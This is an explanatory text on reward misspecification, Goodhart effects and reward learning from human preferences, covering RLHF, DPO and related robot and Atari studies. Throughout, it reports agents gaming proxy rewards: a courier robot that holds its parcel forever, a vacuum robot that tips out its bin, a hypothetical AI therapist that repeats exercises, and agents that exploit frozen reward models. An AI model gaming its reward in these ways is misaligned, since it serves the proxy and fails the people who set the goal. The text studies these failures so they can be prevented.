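A small error in the reward can lead to the worst available outcome even in an environment with three states. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an abstract example that can be illustrated with a courier robot. The robot waits at a depot, where a parcel arrives with probability 1/100 at each step. Once it has a parcel, it can keep holding it or deliver it. After a delivery, it returns to the depot.

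The true reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for holding a parcel and M = 20 for delivering one. The designer knows that a robot has to pick up a parcel before it can deliver it, so her proxy gives M/20, or 1, for holding a parcel. The proxy's other two rewards match the true ones.

This example uses the average reward per step over a long run instead of a discounted return, so the share of time spent in each state replaces the visit counts. For each parcel, a robot that delivers them all spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one holding the parcel and one delivering it.

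| Policy | Waiting | Holding | Delivering | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take a parcel | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver every parcel | 98.0% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Hold the first parcel forever | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1 | 1 |

The trained robot keeps its first parcel forever, so it gets the lowest possible true reward. Under the proxy, a delivery is worth 20 times as much as a step of holding, but the robot then has another long wait. The policy that keeps the parcel spends about 102 times as much time in the holding state as the policy that delivers it, so the designer's error at that state has about 102 times as much effect on the policy that keeps the parcel.

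The behaviour changes abruptly as the error grows. If the proxy gives 0.19 for holding a parcel, the best policy is to deliver every one, and the true reward is 0.19 per step. If it gives 0.20, the best policy is to hold the first parcel forever, and the true reward is −1. The tipping point is about 0.198, so an error of 1.2 is enough when the true rewards range from −1 to 20. In the geometric picture, the best policy is normally at a corner of the polytope. A gradual turn of the reward arrow has no effect until a different corner lies further in its direction, and then the best policy jumps there. (The sudden changes found by Pan and colleagues came from larger networks trained on the same reward.)

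Marklund and colleagues trace this type of error to a confusion between a state's reward and its value. The value, V*, reflects the rewards that a good policy can expect later. Having a parcel is worth 18.6 more than waiting for one, close to the 19.8 for being at the moment of delivery, even though holding it has a negative reward. They describe the confused reward as a blend,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

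where β is the degree of confusion. With these numbers, a β of just over 0.06 makes the robot hold its parcel forever, and the proxy of M/20 corresponds to a β of about 0.10. They proved that for any fixed β above 0, however small, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and parcels are rare enough.

Potential-based shaping can use the same values safely because it rewards only changes in them. The misspecified reward gives the robot credit for its current position at every step, so the robot can collect more reward by standing still.

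In chess, means and ends are easy to separate (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning* lecture notes). A designer can give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, because protecting the queen matters only insofar as it helps a player win. Means and ends are much harder to separate in most tasks.

Two features make the courier's environment sensitive to small errors in the reward. The high-reward state can't be visited often, and a state on the way to it can be visited any number of times even though its true reward is well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever both features are present. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing, partly by asking the patient to resist the urge for a minute. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, it may keep repeating that exercise, because it gets no more reward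 once a cured patient leaves. Similarly, an agent rewarded for steps towards shutting down could lose reward by actually shutting down.

These are thought experiments, and the theorem covers only the three-state environment. The exact blend of reward and value is also unlikely in practice. A provider that noticed the therapist's behaviour would presumably correct it, although another intermediate step might then cause the same problem.

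### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

A proxy often works well at the start of training and badly later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the polytope of visit counts. The paper treats rewards as vectors and measures the difference between two rewards by the angle between them, after removing the parts that affect all policies equally. An angle of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

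A walker in a fenced field wants to get as far north as possible, but her instructions are to go as far as possible in a direction 60 degrees east of north. In the open field she follows the instructions exactly, and every metre she walks takes her half a metre north. After 100 metres she meets a straight fence that runs 20 degrees south of east. She can still get further in the instructed direction by following the fence, gaining 0.64 metres for every metre she walks, but each metre now takes her 0.34 metres south. After 200 metres along the fence, she is 18 metres south of her starting point.

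The field is the polytope, and the walker's position is the current policy. A fence is a face of the polytope, where the policy never takes some action in some state and so can't take it less often. Inside the polytope, training can move straight along the proxy's arrow, which raises the true return as long as the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. At a face, training has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return.

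If training always takes the steepest available route, each turn onto a new face also reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance. The direction of travel gets closer to a right angle with the proxy's arrow, so it is more likely to oppose the true reward's arrow. Karwowski and colleagues did not prove that most training algorithms follow roughly this route, but they expect it because those algorithms also climb in the direction that looks steepest.

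The vacuum robot's returns can rise and fall in the same way if it first learns to vacuum more often and then learns to tip out its bin when the floor is clean.

| Stage of learning | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuums on one step in ten while the floor is dirty | 0.98 | −40.2 |
| Always vacuums while the floor is dirty, then waits | 4.10 | −9.05 |
| Tips out its bin on one step in ten when the floor is clean | 5.69 | −14.7 |
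| Always tips out its bin when the floor is clean | 8.74 | −25.6 |

At first, both returns improve because the robot wastes fewer steps. Once it always vacuums a dirty floor, it can increase the proxy return further only by tipping out dirt.

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They then increased the pressure to optimise each proxy, from nearly random behaviour to close to the best policy for that proxy.

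The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This rate includes very small falls and depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a designer's reward will fail. The falls were less severe for agents that discounted later rewards heavily. The experiments used value iteration, which calculates policies from known transition probabilities, so they test the geometry without the errors and chance effects of model-free training.

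### When to stop training

If the true return rises before it falls, a designer could stop in between, but she can't observe the true return. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit θ on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Training stops at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ‖ < sin(θ) ‖R‖

The left side is the gain in proxy return, J, per unit of distance between the visit counts of the current policy and the next one. ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing the components that affect all policies equally.

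The rule accounts for every true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, so the proxy gain per unit of distance is cos(φ) ‖R‖. The angle between the step and the true reward could then be as large as φ + θ. If φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos(φ) is less than sin(θ), the step might lower the true return.

For the walker, φ is 50 degrees at the fence and θ is 60 degrees. The cosine of φ is 0.64 and the sine of θ is 0.87, so she should stop at the fence, 50 metres north of her starting point. If she knew that the instructions were wrong by no more than 30 degrees, the sine of θ would be 0.5 and she could safely continue.

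This caution can also sacrifice true progress. Suppose the true aim were 120 degrees east of north, which is 60 degrees to the other side of the instructed direction. The fence runs almost exactly that way, so by stopping she would lose nearly a metre of true progress for every metre she could have walked. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true return, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

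The rule also assumes that the designer knows a limit on her own error. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. Visit counts are a further difficulty in large environments, where a program has to estimate them from many runs of each policy. (The same geometry leads to a training method that prepares for the worst true reward within the angle, one of several such precautions.)

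### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

A designer might instead try to make the proxy so accurate that the remaining errors can't matter. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examined whether any test of accuracy short of perfection could guarantee this. Their model has no sequence of actions. The agent makes high-scoring states of the world more probable, and as its power grows without limit, the probability of ending up in the best-scoring states approaches 1. In terms of visit counts, this agent can spend all its time in whichever states it chooses, whereas the courier could spend less than 1% of its time delivering.

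A proxy is called catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives the human value of the outcome to its lowest possible level, no matter how the optimisation concentrates probability on high-scoring states. A large drop from the baseline is not enough to meet this definition.

In a world with finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1, an error about a single state can cause a large failure. For example, consider a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two cases in which one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1.0, a powerful agent trained on it would cause the crash.

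If people give no state the maximum value of 1, a test excludes every catastrophic proxy only if it allows no errors. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so the permitted error rate would have to be below one in a million. The requirement is looser if people give some states a value of 1. For a value function with at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about all of those states and at least one other.

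Suppose a test passes any proxy that differs from human values by more than a small tolerance in only a small fraction of cases. Cross and colleagues proved that, in a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy always passes, however small the tolerance and the fraction. The main step in the proof adds a very thin spike to the value function at the worst state. A test that draws cases at random almost never samples the spike, but an unlimited optimiser will find it. The theorem assumes that values change continuously from state to state and that the test draws cases from a probability density, so no single state has a positive chance of being drawn.

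A proxy can also go wrong without any spike. In their third model, people value several attributes, and the proxy increases with every one of them but trades them off differently. A restaurant agent's attributes might be the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent always ends up on the frontier, where it can't improve one attribute without reducing another. If people would hate even one point on that frontier, some proxy of this kind leads the agent there. For example, the restaurant agent might serve as many meals as possible and ignore whether anyone enjoys them. If every point on the frontier is acceptable, no proxy of this kind can lead to an outcome worse than the least acceptable point.

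These results all concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy with the spike is unnatural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that designers write or programs learn, which their model does not include. The random blends in the earlier experiments are one such distribution, but nobody has shown that real reward errors resemble them.

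## How is a reward learned from human preferences?

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task went better, even if they can't do the task themselves or write a formula for the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used such judgements to train agents. A person compares short video clips of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to output rewards that fit the person's choices, and the agent trains on those rewards. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, so the method also works for robots that people would find hard to control, such as simulated ones with many joints.

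### Three processes in a loop

Three processes run at the same time and feed one another:

- The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy on the reward model's output.
- A program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that she can't tell.
- Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers collected so far, leaving out every "can't tell".

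The reward model makes it practical to train an agent from human feedback, because people have to judge only a small fraction of the agent's steps. In the Atari experiments, the agent needed a reward at each of 50 million steps, and the reward model supplied all of them. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, each between two 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of the total.

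### Turning choices into rewards

People give choices, but the agent needs numbers. Christiano and colleagues linked the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For sums of 3 and 1, this gives 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

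Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss

loss = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons and P₂ = 1 − P₁. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if she chose clip 1 and 2.13 if she chose clip 2. Each update raises the predicted total for the chosen clip and lowers the other, and the push is in proportion to how unexpected the answer was: 0.12 for choosing clip 1, 0.88 for choosing clip 2.

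Although nobody labels individual steps, the network learns rewards for them because similar steps appear in many clips. If people keep choosing clips in which a vacuum robot picks up dirt over otherwise similar clips in which it doesn't, the simplest way to fit their choices is to give a higher reward to the steps where dirt disappears.

Raters also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better, and the basic formula doesn't account for this. If the sums differ by 10, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.00005, so a single slip adds about 10 to the loss and can distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the first example, this changes the probability from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or 0.84. Every answer now has a probability of at least 0.05, so a slip adds at most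 about 3 to the loss.

Comparisons between clips of the same length don't determine the reward's overall level, because adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both sums equally and changes no prediction. But the addition could change the agent's behaviour, since an agent that earns a positive reward at every step benefits from longer episodes. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. They also removed the signals that normally mark the end of an episode, because these reveal part of the task. If an episode stops whenever a robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling matters without any human feedback.

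### An ensemble to choose the questions

The reward model consists of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, so the three tend to differ most where the comparisons contain little information. The agent's reward is the average of their rescaled outputs.

The program also uses the networks' disagreements to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip in each pair people will prefer, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to choosing the most useful comparison. In some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

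### Why policy gradients suited a changing reward

The reward model changes whenever new answers arrive, so the same action in the same state may get a reward of 0.8 early in training and 0.2 later. This is awkward for deep Q-learning, because its replay buffer accumulates rewards from old versions of the reward model.

Policy-gradient methods mostly learn from fresh experience and then discard it, which makes them less sensitive to changes in the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, for the robots. Using policy-gradient methods was a practical choice and not a requirement, since Ibarz and colleagues later used deep Q-learning and computed the rewards as needed.

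### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to score the results. In some runs, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. In other runs, a program provided synthetic labels by always choosing the clip with the higher real reward.

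| | Simulated robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Results with synthetic labels | 700 labels nearly matched training on the real reward, and 1,400 did slightly better | 3,300 labels matched or came close on BeamRider and Pong, but no number tried was enough on Breakout and Space Invaders |
| Results with human labels | Between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, but better on one task | Similar to synthetic labels or slightly worse on most games |

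A learned reward can work better than the real one because it may give the agent more guidance. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the real reward with a similar algorithm. On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to run, people were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

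The agent trained on human labels did worst on Q*bert, where it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves labelled two of the eight robot tasks, so small differences between the results with human and synthetic labels are weak evidence of which labels work better.

The researchers also trained agents to perform behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers also made these comparisons themselves. The evidence of success is video, because there was no true reward to measure.

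Labelling was cheap by the standards of the time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They put the computing for one Atari run at about $25.

### Asking all the questions at the start

In further experiments with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. When they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, so that the reward model stayed fixed while the agent improved, the method worked badly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play indefinitely by repeating the same sequence of moves.

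Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent visits different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most rallies, so its clips probably show many lost points and very few won ones. Clips of a vacuum robot that never tips out its bin provide no evidence about whether tipping it out is bad. Continuing to ask people questions during training lets them judge new behaviour.

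Replacing clips with single frames also hurt the robots' training, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand any clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which that moment no longer took up most of the time spent on a comparison.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested whether comparisons lose information that scores would provide. The program gave the reward model each clip's exact total reward instead of a choice between two clips. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. For the Atari games, where clipping had evened out the size of the rewards, neither method was consistently better.

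### Getting by with fewer labels

Later researchers tried to reduce the number of comparisons. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) made two main changes. They used SAC with a replay buffer and recalculated every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changed, so the agent could keep reusing old experience. They also had the agent explore before anyone labelled anything, with an intrinsic reward for reaching states far from those it had already visited. Without this exploration, the first clips would mostly show the agent twitching on the spot, and a person would have little reason to prefer one clip to another.

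With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, updated to use PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with at least as many labels. With Lee, Smith and Abbeel as the raters, a Hopper trained with PEBBLE learned to backflip from 50 comparisons, while an earlier Hopper backflip used 900. Nobody scored the backflips in either case, so these numbers don't show how many fewer comparisons PEBBLE needs to reach the same quality.

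In one PEBBLE experiment, human feedback also prevented reward hacking. A two-legged robot trained on a standard hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, a robot trained with PEBBLE walked on both legs.

Better questions can reduce the number of labels further. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that a choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information. Disagreement within an ensemble is still the most common way to choose questions for neural reward models, but it can pick pairs that teach the reward model almost nothing. An alternative is to choose the pair with the highest expected information gain,

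I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, which is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. Suppose there are only two networks in the ensemble.

| Probability that clip 1 wins, according to each network | Do they pick different winners? | Uncertainty of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | No | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
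| 0.51 and 0.49 | Yes | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

In the middle row, both networks predict that the person will find the clips about equally good, so neither answer would favour one network over the other. In the last row, her answer would be strong evidence against one of them. Choosing by disagreement or by the uncertainty of the average does not distinguish these two cases.

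Estimating the information gain requires many plausible reward models, and training them separately takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik instead track the uncertainty in a small set of numbers that control the whole network, and update it after each answer. Their method needed no more labels than any of four alternatives and ran much faster. However, the benefit of choosing questions carefully depends on the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that choosing uncertain pairs helped with a four-legged robot but made no difference with two simpler robots.

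Another approach, used in *SURF* (2022), is to have the reward model label extra pairs that people haven't labeled, keeping only the predictions it makes with high confidence. Other methods start from a reward model trained on several related tasks and adapt it with a few new labels, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026).

### From robots to language models

Researchers soon applied the same idea to text, with raters comparing two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model usually gives each complete answer one score, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the scores. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Raters ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then trained the language model with PPO. Raters preferred answers from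 a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The quantity that PPO maximises in this setting has two parts:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The second term penalizes the model for making answers much more probable than they were in the frozen copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that the raters judged.

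### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that this objective can be reached without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from a known result. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective on average is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

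r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is too expensive to calculate, since it involves every possible answer. But both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) adds the same amount to both rewards and drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 then depends only on

d = β log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

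and equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Training adjusts the language model itself to minimise the same loss as before.

The predicted probability of a preference is 0.88 when d is 2. With β = 0.1, this requires answer 1 to become about 485 million times more probable relative to answer 2 than it was in the frozen copy. Raising each of 100 token probabilities by only 22% achieves this, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

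DPO removes a network and the trial-and-error stage of training, but it still uses the comparisons and the formula for how people choose. Its basic form uses a fixed set of comparisons, as the unsuccessful Pong experiment did, so nobody judges the new kinds of answer the model produces as it changes. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting new comparisons and training again.

In robotics, methods that skip the reward model have had mixed results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with a plain reward model, using ten labels per task. On tasks with simulated walking and hopping robots, the reward model scored 65 on average and the other three scored 27, 46 and 59. On robot-arm tasks, the reward model did worse than the others, with a success rate of 31% compared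 with 40% to 42%. Luu and colleagues conclude that learning a reward model is generally more robust when labels are scarce, but their evidence comes partly from methods that add further techniques to the reward model.

### Labels from AI systems

An AI system can also make the comparisons. In Anthropic's 2022 constitutional AI method, a language model picks the less harmful of two answers according to a written list of principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. Yu and colleagues describe similar methods for control tasks, in which a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) compares pictures of an agent's behaviour. Such models can also output a reward directly, by measuring how well an image matches a description of the task. Luu and colleagues note that direct rewards are often noisy and inconsistent, and that useful comparisons depend on carefully written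 prompts.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rank groups of scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining scene. For three scenes with predicted total rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the first as the best is 0.84. The probability of then choosing the second over the third is 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.62. A reward model learns from these rankings, and SAC trains the arm with the learned reward. People don't label the scenes, but they still describe the task and decide what the vision-language model should look for.

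### Preference-based control in 2026

Luu and colleagues report that most earlier studies used up to 500 comparisons on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot movements, and up to 10,000 on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In their own tests, a plain reward model needed 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on D4RL and about 1,000 on Meta-World.

The VOTP method starts with ten labels and infers the rest from similarities between clips. A network trained on videos of everyday human activity turns each clip into a list of numbers, which the program uses to match unlabelled clips to labelled ones. Suppose we have one labelled pair, with a winner and a loser, and two new clips, A and B. The program matches A to the winner with a strength of 0.4 and to the loser with 0.1, and matches B to the winner with 0.1 and to the loser with 0.4. The score for "A is better than B" is 0.4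 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, where a perfect match would score 0.25. If the score is high enough, the pair joins the training data with A as the winner.

With this method, agents scored 92.8 on average on the D4RL tasks and succeeded 68% of the time on Meta-World. Agents trained on the true reward scored 93.6 and succeeded 71% of the time. *SURF*, which uses the reward model's own predictions as labels, raised average success on Meta-World from 31% to 51% but cut the score on one hopping task from 36.5 to 9.3. Luu and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong labels, which came from a reward model trained on very few real ones and then reinforced that model's errors.

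Low label counts are possible partly because these methods get information from elsewhere.

| Study | Comparisons | Who made them | What else the method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | Mostly contractors | Only the agent's own experience |
| Lee, Smith and Abbeel | Up to 1,400 per walking or running task | A program | Exploration before labelling |
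| Lee, Smith and Abbeel, new behaviours | 50 to 200 | The researchers | Exploration before labelling |
| Luu and colleagues, simulation | 10 per task | Mostly a program | Recorded behaviour, 10,000 to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, a video network |
| Luu and colleagues, real robot | 5 or 10 per task | A person | 50 demonstrations per task, 2,000 or 3,000 unlabelled pairs, a video network |

With VOTP, the real robot lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts and opened a drawer in seven of ten. With a plain reward model, it succeeded five times out of ten at each task. Ten attempts per task are too few to measure the difference precisely.

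Other researchers ask raters for more detail instead of trying to reduce the number of labels. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) argues that "which is better overall?" is often a bad question. In one task, a robot must move toast onto a plate with a spatula. If one robot uses its fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, raters may reasonably disagree about which did better.

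Torne and colleagues let raters name their own criteria, such as speed or care, and choose the better of two videos on each. For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs of videos and made 1,477 judgements, using 41 labels for the criteria. The reward model takes a criterion as an extra input and outputs a score for that criterion, and the policy learns to act in ways that match requested scores. Each judgement took about half as long as giving a single overall preference, because raters watched each pair once and answered about five questions about it.

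Across four real-world tasks, the method outperformed the next best method by 38 percentage points. In a simulated object-sorting task, however, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the same number of overall preferences, and the margins of error overlap.

### What people still specify

When a reward is learned from preferences, the designer gives raters instructions instead of writing a formula, and the instructions can be almost as specific as a formula. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge the Hopper first by how far its centre moved to the right and then, if the clips were roughly tied, by how high the centre was. For Enduro, telling raters to favour staying level with other cars instead of passing them produced an agent that behaved differently.

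Designers also decide what the raters can see. The original robot tasks included a penalty for using too much force, which Christiano and colleagues removed because force is not visible in a video. Comparisons of these clips would not teach the agent to reduce wear on the motors, even if the designer cared about it. Clip length also affects the ratings. Most raters would dislike a one-second clip of the vacuum robot tipping out its bin, but they would like a clip of it vacuuming up the same dirt afterwards if the clip was too short to show where the dirt came from.

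The instructions were meant to control how raters handled this missing context. Atari raters had to play each game for five minutes before starting, then judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had reached that situation. If one clip began just after the agent had died, they were to treat it as average play.

Finally, someone has to choose the model of how people make choices, including the 10% rate of random answers and the assumption that raters add up everything in a clip with equal weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) changes the equal-weight assumption. Its robot works out which aspects of a task a person's demonstrations left unclear, asks about those aspects, and tells the person to focus on them. It then interprets the answer as though only those aspects affected it.

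Suppose a robot is carrying coffee past a person and a laptop, and an annotator compares two routes. Route A earns 1 more reward than route B for its distance from the person and 2 less for its distance from the laptop. The usual formula gives a probability of 0.27 that the annotator will choose A. If the annotator considers only the distance from the person, the new formula gives 0.73. Choosing A would be unlikely under the usual formula and would change the estimated importance of both distances, whereas under the new formula it would change only the importance of the distance from the person.

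In simulations, asking about the unclear aspects improved results by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, both the choice of questions and the explanations helped the robot recover the intended reward. The explanations work only if people follow them, because the robot will misinterpret answers from a rater who keeps worrying about the laptop.

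## Do learned rewards avoid misspecification?

A reward model learned from people's choices replaces the hand-written formula, but it is still a proxy for what people want, and training still pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highly. Learned rewards can therefore fail in the same way as hand-written ones, although the errors have different sources.

### Deep Q-learning without a game score

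Ibarz and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent on nine Atari games without giving it the score. They covered the score on the screen and removed the signals for losing a life or ending a game, so that the agent could not work out the reward from them. Training had four stages:

1. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game.
2. The agent learned to imitate these demonstrations. Part of its training loss pushed the Q-value of the expert's action above the Q-values of all other actions by a fixed margin.
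3. A labeller compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and a reward model learned from the answers.
4. In each of 500 rounds, the agent played 100,000 steps, the labeller compared new clips and the reward model trained on all the answers so far.

This totals 50 million steps and at most 6,800 labels. The current reward model recomputed the rewards for every training batch, so old experience never had outdated rewards.

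In most runs, a program labelled the clips by picking the one with the higher game score. The table shows average scores from runs that used all 6,800 labels, plus automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the early agent's.

| Game | Expert tester | Agent with learned reward | Same algorithm with real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
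| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The real score worked better in seven of the nine games. But it gave the agent a reward at every step, whereas the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

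The paper gives two counts of the games in which the method beat pure imitation. The abstract gives seven, while the results section gives all except Private Eye, which would be eight. The discussion links the figure of seven to runs with only about 1,000 comparisons, which may explain the difference. The imitation scores appear only in a chart, so the counts can't be checked against a table.

Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely achieves anything. With preferences alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Across the games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

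The results show that deep Q-learning can work with a learned reward. Without demonstrations, the agent scored higher than Christiano and colleagues' policy-gradient agent in Breakout (100 points to 20) but lower in Beamrider (3,000 to 10,000).

### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

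The labels came from the game score, so careless raters did not cause the errors in the learned rewards. One cause was that each label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, so the reward model can place the reward slightly too early or too late. The learned rewards generally matched the real ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25.

Suppose every clip in which the vacuum robot picks up dirt also shows it driving up to the dirt. A reward model that rewards driving up to the dirt fits the labels just as well as one that rewards picking it up. A robot trained with the first model could drive up to the dirt, back away and drive up again, without ever picking it up.

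A new agent trained on a frozen reward model may find exploits that the first agent never tried, and no labeller can give those exploits low ratings.

### What raters see and what they reward

When contractors replaced the program as labellers, results were similar in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. In tests with simulated mistakes, similar error rates had little effect in most games but significantly worsened results in Montezuma's Revenge.

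Other problems came from what the contractors were trying to reward. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, although the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. They also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour.

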